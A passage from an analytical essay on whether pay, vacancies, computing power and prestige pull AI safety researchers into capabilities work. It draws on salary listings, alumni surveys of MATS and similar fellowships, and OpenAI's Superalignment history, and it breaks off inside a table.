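The comparison with professors also does not show that safety researchers would respond to pay in the same way. Gofman and Jin thought that pay had probably driven many of the departures, but they did not test this by comparing professors who had received different offers. An AI professor who joins Google can often continue with the same subject, whereas a safety researcher who moves to capabilities work gives up the purpose of the old job. A safety researcher may also think that the new employer's products might cause a catastrophe, an objection that most of the professors had no reason to hold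 and that extra pay would have to overcome. However, many safety researchers already work at frontier labs, where moving to a capabilities team might only mean working with different colleagues.

### Drift towards what managers can measure

A company can end up doing less safety work even if none of its safety researchers leave. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper about employees who divide their attention between several tasks. If an employer can measure the results of one task but not another, a bonus for the first also discourages the second, because employees could have spent that time earning the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests do not measure them.

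Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week cares about safety, and the first hour she spends on it is worth $60 to her. Each further hour is worth $2 less than the one before. If her company pays a fixed salary, she works on safety for 30 hours, after which another hour has no value to her, and spends the other 10 on the product. A $20 bonus for each hour of product work cuts her safety work to 20 hours, and a $40 bonus cuts it to 10. A better chance of promotion would have the same effect as a bonus. Her job title would stay the same in every case.

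AI companies can measure product gains in revenue, users and test scores. Safety is harder to measure, partly because success often means that something did not happen. Researchers also disagree on how to score it, as the disagreement among safety benchmarks showed. Some safety work does produce clear numbers, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The theory therefore also predicts that researchers on safety teams will drift towards questions with a clear score.

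Managers face the same incentives as their staff. A manager judged by product launches has a reason to reassign safety researchers to the next launch, as the reassignment claim describes. But Holmström and Milgrom also showed how an employer can limit the problem. It can pay a fixed salary with no bonus for the measurable task, even if it could measure that task perfectly. It can also put hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, so that they don't compete with other tasks for one person's attention.

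The second remedy is an argument for separate safety teams. When a company closes such a team and moves its members to product teams, their safety work may begin to compete with tasks that managers find easier to reward, even if safety stays in every member's job description. This is a prediction, and its strength depends on how the company sets pay and promotion. Researchers who care a great deal about safety would also shift less of their time to the rewarded tasks. In the example, if every hour of safety work were worth more than $40 to the researcher, a reward of $40 would change nothing.

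### Analysts who join the banks they rate

The prospect of a job elsewhere can change how people do the job they have. Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and banks that sell the investments they rate often hire the agencies' analysts. An analyst who hopes for such a job could be lenient to please the bank, or she could work harder to show her skill. A safety tester at a nonprofit or government institute is in a somewhat similar position, because the lab whose model she tests might later offer her a job.

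There is evidence that some credit rating analysts were lenient. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. The same analysts did not inflate their ratings of other firms, so general optimism is an unlikely explanation. Jiang, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities*, used LinkedIn profiles to trace analysts who had joined issuers of these securities. The more of them an issuer employed, the more likely its new issues were to have inflated ratings. This is only a correlation, and it could also arise if former analysts know how to get good ratings from an agency.

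In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found that investment banks were also more likely to hire accurate analysts. She followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of them later joined a prestigious investment bank, and 13% joined one whose deals they had personally rated. She measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected the analysts' ratings. Banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of colleagues who rated similar products at the same time.

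Banks might have hired analysts who were already accurate. To test whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts more careful, Kempf tracked how the same analyst's work changed when banks' demand for staff shifted suddenly. She did the same when colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other products left. When the likelihood of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

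Yet she also found signs of favours. Analysts who were optimistic about a bank's deal were more likely to be hired by that bank, although being optimistic in general did not help them get a bank job. Banks may therefore have wanted skilled analysts, while some also rewarded those who had viewed their deals favourably. Kempf concluded that banning analysts from joining banks whose deals they had recently rated would harm their effort less than banning them from joining banks in general.

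The encouraging half of this evidence applies less well to AI safety. Ratings can be checked against whether investments later lose money, and Moody's corrected many of its ratings within a few years. A warning that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may never be tested this way, because the company fixes the fault or nobody tries to use the model for that purpose. A lab would then struggle to tell which testers had been accurate, but could easily see which had been lenient. Testers can still show technical skill in other ways, such as by finding faults that a company can reproduce.

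The studies also focus on analysts' judgement before they changed jobs and contain little about what they did afterwards, so they cannot show whether a tester who joins a lab goes into safety or capabilities work. Testers with strong beliefs about the danger may be harder to influence than credit analysts were, since leniency would mean helping to release something they fear. But labs may prefer to hire the testers who were least worried to begin with. These recruits could then look as if the prospect of a job had made them lenient, even if none of them had changed their minds.

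## Pay, job openings and computing power in safety and capabilities roles

AI labs mostly advertise similar base salaries for safety and capabilities researchers at the same company. Salaries differ more between employers, and the widest differences are among a few researchers at the top. But base salary is probably less than half of what a typical frontier-lab researcher earns, and the labs don't publish the rest.

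### Salaries within one company

In June 2026 OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 a year, plus equity (shares in the company, or rights to them), for its Pretraining Safety role. It offers the same salary range for the RL/Reasoning role on its capabilities team. It also offers this range for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a safety role on the team that prepares for extreme threats, and for *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, a mostly capabilities role on a team that trains models with artificial data and environments.

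OpenAI's two alignment posts differ from the usual pay range. *Researcher, Alignment Science* has the usual maximum but starts at $250,000, which is $45,000 lower. The job includes research for publication, so the lower starting pay would fit Stern's finding that scientists accept less pay for the freedom to publish. It could also mean that OpenAI will consider less experienced people. *Researcher, Alignment* has the usual minimum but goes up to $500,000, which is $55,000 more than the capabilities posts. The maximum in OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment* was $440,000 in October 2025, so the maximum for alignment posts rose by about 14% in roughly a year.

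Anthropic is the only company with a visible pay gap between safety and capabilities teams. In January 2026, it offered $315,000 to $340,000 for a safety role in alignment science and $340,000 to $425,000 for a capabilities role, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. But it also offered $340,000 to $425,000 for a role in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Much of this research is safety work, so Anthropic did not offer lower pay for all safety roles.

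By March, the pay range for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* had risen to $350,000 to $500,000, an increase of 11% at the bottom and 47% at the top. In June, a job board listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* at $350,000 to $850,000. The two roles now had the same minimum, but the maximum was $350,000 higher in pretraining. Some of that difference may be due to the three months between the advertisements. Anthropic has also advertised interpretability research at $350,000 to $850,000, so the higher maximum is not confined to capabilities teams.

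Google DeepMind's salaries are lower but almost identical for safety and capabilities work. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) both list $174,000 to $253,000, and *Research Engineer, Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) lists $174,000 to $252,000.

| Company | Post | Kind of work | Base salary | Date |
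|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pretraining Safety | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Alignment Science | Safety | $250,000–$445,000 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Risk Mitigations | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Alignment | Safety | $295,000–$500,000 | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI | RL/Reasoning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI | Synthetic RL | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | Autumn 2026 |
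| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Safety | $315,000–$340,000 | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pre-training | Capabilities | $340,000–$425,000 | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Loss of Control | Safety | $174,000–$253,000 | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | Safety | $174,000–$253,000 | July 2026 |
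| Google DeepMind | Pretraining | Capabilities | $174,000–$252,000 | April 2026 |

Google DeepMind's pretraining role requires at least five years of experience, all in designing models that run efficiently. Its alignment role requires three years and its loss-of-control role two. Another of its capabilities posts, *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026), also requires about two years but pays only $147,000 to $210,000. Judged by years alone, someone early in their career would earn more in safety. But minimum years are a rough guide to seniority, and three or four posts are too few to establish that safety roles pay more.

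The similar salaries are slightly surprising, because employers can usually pay less for work that people value for its own sake. OpenAI may use one pay scale for most of its researchers. It may also have to match what safety applicants could earn elsewhere in the company, since it wants reinforcement learning experience for both its Alignment Science and Synthetic RL posts. Either way, base salary gives researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind little reason to move from safety to capabilities teams.

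OpenAI advertised a base salary of $550,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). This is above every OpenAI range in the table, but the job is a management role, and OpenAI had no dedicated permanent head of preparedness when it advertised. Determining whether OpenAI pays extra for safety leadership would require knowing what it pays the head of a capabilities group of similar size.

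### What salary ranges leave out

OpenAI offers equity on top of its advertised salaries, and performance bonuses for some employees. Google DeepMind lists a target bonus of 15% for its alignment role, which would raise the pay range to about $200,000 to $291,000. It doesn't say how much equity a new employee can expect.

Equity and bonuses can be worth more than the salary. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says most frontier-lab researchers earn around $1 million a year. This is a rough estimate based on pay data for mid-level researchers at OpenAI. If a hypothetical researcher earning that much had a salary of $445,000, the top of the usual range, the other $555,000 would come from equity and bonuses. Two OpenAI researchers with the same advertised salary range could therefore have very different total pay.

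| Invented first-year pay | Safety researcher | Capabilities researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $330,000 | $430,000 |
| Equity for the year | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Signing bonus | None | $200,000 |
| Total | $630,000 | $1,430,000 |

Both salaries are between $295,000 and $445,000, but the advertisements don't rule out the capabilities researcher receiving more than twice the safety researcher's total pay, or the reverse.

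Some of the difference in pay could come from seniority. If a capabilities team recruits mostly senior researchers and a safety team mostly recent graduates, average pay will differ even if both teams use the same pay ranges. This wouldn't necessarily tempt anyone to switch, because a junior safety researcher who moved to capabilities would still earn a junior salary.

Pay can also diverge after people join. A company may give an employee a raise to stop them from accepting an outside offer. If more companies compete for pretraining specialists than for alignment specialists, these raises would gradually make pretraining better paid, even if the starting ranges stayed the same. OpenAI reserves the right to change base pay according to individual performance, team results or market conditions, so raises may favour work whose results are easy to measure.

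Equity affects where people move as well as how much they earn. Companies usually release it over several years, and employees who leave early lose the rest. This discourages safety researchers from leaving a lab for a nonprofit, but not from moving to a capabilities team at the same lab.

### Labs, universities and nonprofits

A safety researcher can often get a large raise by doing the same kind of work for a different employer. Google DeepMind's salary range for alignment research tops out at $253,000, while Anthropic's starts at $350,000. Equity might narrow or widen that gap. Anthropic also offers high salaries outside California. In January 2026, it offered £250,000 to £270,000 for alignment science in London, where the UK's AI Security Institute also recruits.

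For someone leaving a university, the raise can be much larger. Epoch AI puts the pay of an American postdoc at about $50,000, and the bottom of OpenAI's usual range is almost six times that. A postdoc who studies alignment could get that raise by joining a lab's safety team, without doing capabilities work. Fellows at programmes such as MATS are in a similar position. Their funding ends within months, so the relevant salaries are those of the jobs they can get next.

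Salary comparisons understate the gap between what labs pay and what nonprofits and government institutes pay, because only the labs can give staff shares. METR, the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, have none to give. Even if METR matched a lab researcher's $445,000 salary, it would pay less than half of the roughly $1 million in total pay that Epoch AI considers typical. To match the total, it would have to pay the rest in cash from donations. Staff at these organisations may well accept less because they value independence or distrust the labs. How much less depends on the labs' equity grants, which are not public.

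The best-documented pay gap is between the labs and universities, and the labs' equity probably creates a similar gap with nonprofits. Higher pay should most directly draw safety researchers into the labs, including the labs' own safety teams. A tester who leaves METR for Anthropic's alignment team is still doing safety work, although independent testing has lost a person. But that tester now works at a company with many capabilities jobs and could take one without giving up the higher pay.

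### The very highest pay

Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier labs make more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues. It attributes this partly to the superstar effect, an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. Small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a large market and several slightly less able people cannot replace that person.

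Epoch AI thinks a small advantage in research skill can lead to a large difference in pay, because less skilled researchers are poor substitutes and a single insight can improve a product used by many people. Suppose a lab has enough computing power to run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them, and an exceptional one from three. Hiring a second very good researcher hardly helps, because they would probably find the same two insights. The third insight improves a model that serves almost a billion people, so the lab may pay an enormous amount for it. By this reasoning, one researcher could earn thirty times as much as another without being nearly thirty times as good.

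Other factors may also raise the top salaries. Labs that think they are racing for a huge prize will pay heavily for a small advantage. Senior researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, and many of them manage teams. Epoch AI says it knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality, so nobody can say how much of the pay each factor explains.

The most famous offers are the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly used to recruit top researchers from OpenAI in 2025. Spread over four years, such a package would be worth $25 million a year, about 25 times Epoch AI's figure for a typical frontier-lab researcher. Epoch AI does not separate safety from capabilities researchers, so its estimates cannot show whether anyone in safety has received an offer this large. Its example researcher, Noam Brown, works on OpenAI's reasoning models.

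The superstar effect could apply to safety researchers, since a better safeguard also reaches every user of a model. But a company earns money from a better product, while much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who pay it nothing. Secrecy probably matters too, because OpenAI wants its Alignment Science researchers to produce work that outsiders can read, and a rival has less reason to pay for knowledge that is already published. I'd therefore expect fewer enormous offers for safety work, but this reasoning isn't evidence about actual offers.

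A lab could also make a safety researcher an enormous offer to do capabilities work, if it thought their judgement about experiments would carry over. This is the most worrying way that safety work could lose people to capabilities work. Few would leave, but they could include the senior researchers whom safety teams most need to supervise others.

### How many jobs are open

People also end up in capabilities work because it has more vacancies. Most of the 817 openings OpenAI listed in September 2026 were outside research, in areas such as sales, hardware and data centres. Of the research openings, 13 were in its Safety Systems and Alignment teams, and 27 were in teams that mainly train models or improve their abilities, including Agents, Post-training, Reasoning and Training.

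The ratio depends on which jobs one counts. Engineers who make training runs faster contribute to capabilities without having "research" in their titles, and other engineers build tools for safety teams. The table starts with research jobs, then adds these engineers, and finally adds the team that builds Codex.

| Openings at OpenAI, September 2026 | Safety | Capabilities or product | Safety share |
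|---|---|---|---|
| Research posts only | 13 | 27 | 33% |
| Adding other posts in Safety Systems, Inference and Runtime | 15 | 37 | 29% |
| Adding the Codex engineering team | 15 | 53 | 22% |

All three counts leave out the staff who enforce rules against misuse and most of the people who build OpenAI's products. They also rely on team names, and OpenAI calls two of the 27 capabilities posts only "Research Engineer" and "Research Scientist", either of which could involve safety. OpenAI was hiring for both capabilities and safety in at least one area, with one post for recursive self-improvement and another for recursive self-improvement safety.

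Even so, 27 of the 40 research posts were in capabilities, about two for each safety post. If researchers willing to do either kind of work had filled all 40, 27 of them would have gone into capabilities even if pay had been equal. Most researchers do have a preference, but some who want safety work fail to get it. MATS had about 18 applicants for each offer in its summer 2026 round. Someone rejected by several safety employers may take a capabilities job because it is available, and higher pay for safety staff would not change that unless there were also more safety jobs.

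Vacancies are weaker evidence of whether safety teams are growing. OpenAI might have advertised 13 safety posts to expand those teams or to replace 13 people who had left, and safety researchers moving to capabilities work would create vacancies too. The list also changes quickly. The Pretraining Safety post from June was gone by September because OpenAI had either filled or withdrawn it.

### Models and computing power

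Some safety research requires access to a lab's models and training process. OpenAI's Pretraining Safety researchers look for unsafe behaviour as it first appears during training. Outsiders who see only the finished product cannot do this. Anthropic's alignment scientists assess new models before their release, and Google DeepMind wants its safety engineers to build controls into systems that people already use. A researcher may therefore join a lab to do safety research, even if a university or nonprofit offers the same salary.

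This attraction need not lead researchers into capabilities work, because the labs offer it to safety staff too. It may partly explain why Akcigit and colleagues found young researchers increasingly moving to large firms, but they did not distinguish between safety and capabilities jobs.

Safety and capabilities teams at the same lab may compete for computing power. Epoch AI describes frontier labs as short of it and able to run only a limited number of experiments. If managers give most of the computing power to capabilities teams, a safety researcher might switch teams to run larger experiments, even at the same salary. Labs rarely disclose how they divide their computing power, but in 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of what it had secured by then.

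Even a published share of computing power would be hard to interpret without the number of researchers on each side. Suppose a lab gives 10% of its computing power for experiments to 20 safety researchers and 90% to 100 capabilities researchers. Each safety researcher then has 0.5% of the total and each capabilities researcher has 0.9%, so moving from safety to capabilities would nearly double a researcher's computing power. With only 10 safety researchers, each would have 1%, slightly more than each capabilities researcher. Some research also needs less computing power. OpenAI wants its Pretraining Safety team to find and reduce risks without waiting for full-scale training runs, so some safety research may need far less than building the model did.

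### Prestige

There is little direct evidence on whether capabilities work carries more prestige than safety work, or whether prestige makes anyone switch. The labs' job advertisements suggest that each type of work has its own kind of prestige. OpenAI presents its reasoning team as the creator of o1 and o3, which are famous well beyond the field. Its Alignment Science team can offer researchers a public reputation through published papers, whereas the team behind o1 could say little publicly about how the model worked.

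High pay could itself add prestige. If researchers treat a very large offer as proof of ability, a few such offers could make capabilities work seem more impressive to thousands of people who will never receive one. Stern's method could help to test this. Researchers who had both safety and capabilities offers could report the pay, computing power and seniority of each, and which one they accepted. If they regularly chose capabilities jobs that were no better in any of these respects, prestige would be a plausible explanation, though they might also find the work more interesting.

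## Follow-up surveys of people trained in AI safety

If capabilities jobs draw people out of safety work, the effect should appear early among people who have just trained for the field. A fellowship's funding runs out within months, most fellows have no lab shares to lose by moving, and at least one lab, OpenAI, advertises more research posts in capabilities than in safety. In 2023 MATS described the criticism that training programmes encourage talented people who end up furthering capabilities as a real and important concern. Estimates from later follow-ups of former fellows range from about 1% to about 10% working in capabilities. The estimates differ mostly because each follow-up misses different people and classifies jobs differently.

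### One person in 72

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them, or 46% of those asked, answered in time. About 35 of the respondents (49%) worked or interned on alignment or on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is untrustworthy. About 21 (29%) did alignment research independently, and one (1.4%) worked or interned on capabilities. The other 15 or so gave different answers.

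MATS later reported in a correction that three alumni within the survey's scope had chosen "capabilities", but two of them had responded too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three did pretraining work at Anthropic, one of whom described the job as both alignment and pretraining. Pretraining can serve a safety aim, so a count based on the aim of each job might be lower than three.

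Adding just two late answers to the original 72 triples the count, from 1 of 72 to 3 of 74, or 4%. That percentage is probably too high for everyone who eventually replied, because other alumni may also have answered late and named safety jobs.

The survey's count of people still in safety is also imprecise. An independent researcher may have a grant and a two-year plan, or may be filling time between job applications. Both count as having stayed in the field, although the second could be in a capabilities job by the next survey.

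### The 85 who did not answer

If 72 people were 46% of those asked, MATS asked about 157, and about 85 did not answer in time. Let r be the share of those 85 who worked on capabilities. The share among all 157 is then:

(1 + 85r) / 157

Based on the survey's answers alone, the share who worked on capabilities could be anywhere from 0.6% (1/157, if none of the 85 did) to 55% (86/157, if all of them did).

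| Share of the 85 in capabilities work | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 1.4%, the same as among respondents | 1.4% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 27.7% |
| All | 54.8% |

The correction raises the lower end of this range to 3/157, or 1.9%, since three alumni are known to have chosen "capabilities". This assumes they described their jobs accurately. The upper end does not change, because the two late respondents were already among the 85.

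The 55% figure is implausible because it assumes that everyone who didn't respond went to work on capabilities. People also ignore surveys because they are busy or have changed their email address. But 1.4% is hard to defend too, since alumni who have left safety work are probably less likely to respond. Two of the three people who reported working on capabilities responded late, and late respondents often resemble people who never respond.

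The respondents may also have been unusual in how few of them worked on capabilities. If 8 of the 157 MATS alumni (about 5%) did, a random sample of 72 would include at most one of them only about 5% of the time. So if the true share was 5% or more, capabilities workers were probably less likely than other alumni to answer.

### Looking people up instead

Researchers can avoid the problem of non-response by reading public profiles. One independent researcher did this by hand for 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships. The largest groups were 218 people from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which trains people for work on AI governance. The researcher estimated that around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs but not explicitly on safety teams.

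That researcher said that the work was quick, that AI tools extracted some of the data, and that decisions about who worked in AI safety relied on judgement about each person rather than a formal definition. The researcher advised readers to treat the results as a rough indication.

The 4.5% could overstate the share in capabilities work. Even with perfect profiles, it could include a lab's policy advisers and lawyers, who work outside its safety teams but do not make its models more capable. A governance fellowship is a natural route to such a policy job. An alignment researcher whose profile says only "Member of Technical Staff" could also be counted among the 30 by mistake.

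Other errors would make the figure too low. It leaves out people who do capabilities work at smaller companies or universities. The 647 also include some who were still in a fellowship and had not had the chance to leave. After their first fellowship, 11% of the 647 did another, including 20% of those from ERA, another of the nine. Those still in a second fellowship remain in the field but don't yet know whether they can get a permanent job in it.

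Combining nine programmes may hide differences between them, and the published estimate has no breakdown by programme. Technical fellows are better qualified for capabilities jobs than governance fellows or the journalists trained by one of the programmes. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would make up 14% of the 218 MATS people in the count, which is about the highest share this evidence allows. The true share is probably well below that, because some of the 30 must have come from other programmes.

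### Fellows who wanted lab jobs and did not get them

A smaller follow-up gives a better idea of what people do after a fellowship. From April to July 2024, 36 fellows extended their research at MATS. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of them answered questions about their work. Eleven worked full-time on safety, four did some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. One person had joined a frontier lab in a technical job outside safety. MATS presumably counted that person among the four doing some safety-related work, since the three groups add up to 18.

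Of the 18 fellows who took part in the follow-up, one (5.6%) was in such a job. The other 18 did not take part, so the total could have been from 1 to 19 of the 36 fellows, or 3% to 53%. The sample is too small to add much to the estimate of how many people move from safety work to capabilities work.

Most of these MATS fellows had hoped to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Sixteen fellows answered a survey near the end of the extension, and at least 60% of them worried about their technical readiness. They said that leading labs ask for three to five years of engineering experience. A majority were also unsure which direction to take, including whether to aim for a lab's safety team or a newer organisation.

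More of the 18 were out of work than had taken a lab job outside safety, so the labs were not outbidding safety employers for most of this group. For junior researchers like these, the shortage of safety jobs may matter more than high pay elsewhere. MATS noted that there were fewer safety positions than people who wanted them, and it planned to provide more career coaching and backup options.

One of the 18 was building skills in industry, outside AI safety. If that person later returns with the experience that labs require, the December 2024 survey will have recorded as a loss someone who was preparing to work in the field. Five months is a short time to judge a career. The survey is also old for this job market, and labs may have been more willing to hire fellows who finished in 2026.

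### Where "eight to one" comes from

In early 2026, a staff member at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds MATS, published an essay called *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. A reader asked in the comments how far such training leads people into capabilities work. One reply quoted the 2024 survey and calculated that about 3 people went into capabilities for every 100 who went into safety. Another commenter gave a less reassuring figure, writing that "longitudinal MATS career data" showed 8 alumni in safety roles for every 1 in a capabilities role.

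The second commenter called the former fellows "our alumni", so presumably worked at MATS. The discussion probably took place around March 2026. The commenter did not say how many people the ratio covered, when the data dated from or how jobs were sorted, but thought that even a far worse ratio would leave the programme neutral on balance.

A ratio of 8 to 1 means that one in nine alumni working in either safety or capabilities is in capabilities. The share of all alumni in capabilities also depends on how many do neither. MATS stated in a call for applicants to its summer 2026 programme that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. If the ratio covers the same people and uses the same definitions, 10% of alumni are in capabilities and 10% are doing something else. The capabilities share would then be about seven times the 1.4% from the 2024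 survey.

The two results are closer than they look, because a ratio with only one person on one side changes a lot when a second or third is counted. The table recalculates the 2024 ratio in four ways. The safety numbers come from the published percentages and exclude any late answers.

| How one counts the 2024 answers | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control jobs | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 |
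| Adding independent researchers | 56 | 1 | 56 to 1 |
| Jobs only, with the two late capabilities answers | 35 | 3 | 12 to 1 |
| Independent researchers and the late answers | 56 | 3 | 19 to 1 |

Two late questionnaires therefore lower the ratio for jobs from 35:1 to about 12:1, most of the way to 8:1. The 12:1 figure is somewhat too low if safety researchers also answered late, but the drop shows that the original ratio can't support a strong conclusion.

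Much of the remaining difference could come from who was counted. If the longitudinal data come from looking up every former fellow, they include people who ignored the questionnaire. Alumni may also have moved gradually. If 2% moved to capabilities work each year and none returned, about 8% would have moved after four years. Or MATS may have changed its definition of capabilities work to include every technical job at an AI company outside a safety team. Steady drift would mean that the share will keep rising, whereas a new definition could have raised it without any alumni changing jobs.

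The 80% figure also needs some caution. When MATS advertised the same round, it gave "about 80%" for all its alumni, not just those who graduated before 2025. Recent graduates may well have stayed at about the same rate, but MATS did not need to be precise in an advertisement. It is also unclear how MATS counted doctoral students or alumni it could not trace.

### A plausible range

Among the 157 alumni of 2024, the three known answers imply that at least about 2% work on capabilities, if those answers are accurate. If MATS is right that about four-fifths of its older alumni work in safety, the share can hardly exceed 20%, and the 8 to 1 ratio suggests about 10%. The count of public profiles gives 4.5% across all nine programmes, with an extreme upper figure of 14% for MATS.

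A share of 4.5% would mean about 7 of the 157. One of them answered on time, so the other 6 would be among the 85 who did not. That is 7% of the group, five times the rate among respondents, which is believable for a survey about loyalty to a field. A share of 10% would require about 15 of the 85, or roughly one in six. That difference between respondents and non-respondents would be large but not absurd, and some of the 15 could have moved after 2024. A share much higher than 10% would mean that MATS is badly wrong about where its alumni work.

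So the best estimate is between 2% and 10%, and the published 1.4% is probably too low. The estimate applies to MATS, an unusually selective program whose fellows work with established safety researchers. Someone who has taken a short online course has less invested in the field and may have fewer ways into it.

MATS could improve on this without another large survey. Suppose it picked 30 of the 85 non-respondents at random, found all of them, and learned that 2 worked on capabilities. The estimate for the whole group would be:

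(1 + 85 × 2/30) / 157 ≈ 4.2%

With a sample of 30, the usual 95% margin of error would run from about 1% to 13%, which is still wide but far narrower than 0.6% to 55%. Surveying the sample would take perhaps a week of emails and phone calls. Sending the same voluntary questionnaire to three times as many alumni would not narrow the range this much if the same kinds of people ignored it.

### The 2025 survey

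An unsigned online analysis describes a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. The survey had 123 respondents, and the analysis uses 106 of them. This survey would naturally update the 2024 one, but the figures on employers look wrong.

For each cohort, the analysis lists the share at an AI safety organisation and the share at a frontier lab. For the most recent cohort, of 18 people, these are 94% and 100%. The two can overlap, because a person on a lab's safety team might tick both. But across all the cohorts, the figures would put about 81% of respondents at frontier labs, including all four from the 2024 extension, even though its members had found those labs hard to enter. The accompanying text also gives the share at safety organisations as 50% to over 80%, depending on the cohort, but no cohort in the table is below 83%.

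Some of this may be a coding error, or respondents may have named the lab where their mentor worked. The programme runs two cohorts a year, so respondents in the latest ones had probably only just finished, if they had finished at all. The analysis has no category for capabilities work, so even if its columns were right, it could not show people moving there from safety work. Its results on what alumni thought they had gained are more believable. For example, 30 respondents mentioned a stronger résumé.

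### What trainees would have done instead

A former fellow in a capabilities job is a loss to safety only if they would otherwise have done safety work. Some would have gone into capabilities even without safety training.

The number of alumni in capabilities jobs does not show how many people the training sent there, because some may have been heading there already. Suppose 4 people in a cohort of 50 were heading for capabilities work before they joined. If 2% to 10% of the cohort went into capabilities afterwards, that would be 1 to 5 people, so the programme may have moved about as many people away from capabilities as towards it. The 4 is invented, and it would be hard to replace with a real number from a survey, because people are not very good at saying what they would have done without the training.

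Recording what people did before a programme stops it from taking credit for those who already worked on AI safety. The organisers of one introductory course estimated that 18 of the 342 people they admitted, or 5%, were already doing so, and later searched public profiles for signs of safety work. This comparison doesn't show whether the others went into capabilities work or an unrelated field such as medicine, unless someone records that too.

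In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on reducing global catastrophic risks, and asked each for the four strongest influences on their career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's own team was funding. Six people, or 2%, named MATS, which was still new. According to the essay, the sample was ad hoc and came partly from the training organisations themselves, and respondents knew who was running the survey.

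This is reasonable evidence that training brings people into the field, but it could not have shown whether people move from safety work into capabilities work. Coefficient Giving was looking for people on a promising path, so it had little reason to include someone whose fellowship had led them to a pretraining team.

The individual stories in the same essay, which its author admits are partly cherry-picked, suggest that people who pass up safety work do not always go into capabilities instead. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, which would have deprived safety of a researcher without adding one to capabilities work. He instead spent a year on AI safety internships, then joined Anthropic, where he found that interpretability suited him.

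## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's long public record shows what one company has done with safety researchers after hiring them, which surveys of former trainees reveal little about. Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed three teams it had set up to prepare for advanced AI or to keep that AI safe and beneficial. In July 2026, it put its remaining safety teams under a research executive. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it.

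OpenAI has closed safety teams and moved members to other teams. For most of these people, nobody outside the company can tell whether they still work on safety. Critics often treat this kind of absorption as proof that the people moved have stopped doing so. Two reassignments are well documented, both of people who had led Preparedness.

### Superalignment

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

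The team published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But it struggled to get computing power, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, although it had never come close to using the promised 20%. One source said the shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team received about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

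Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. In July 2023, OpenAI said that "over the next four years" it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether that meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. If all the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the three readings would give the team these amounts.

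| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
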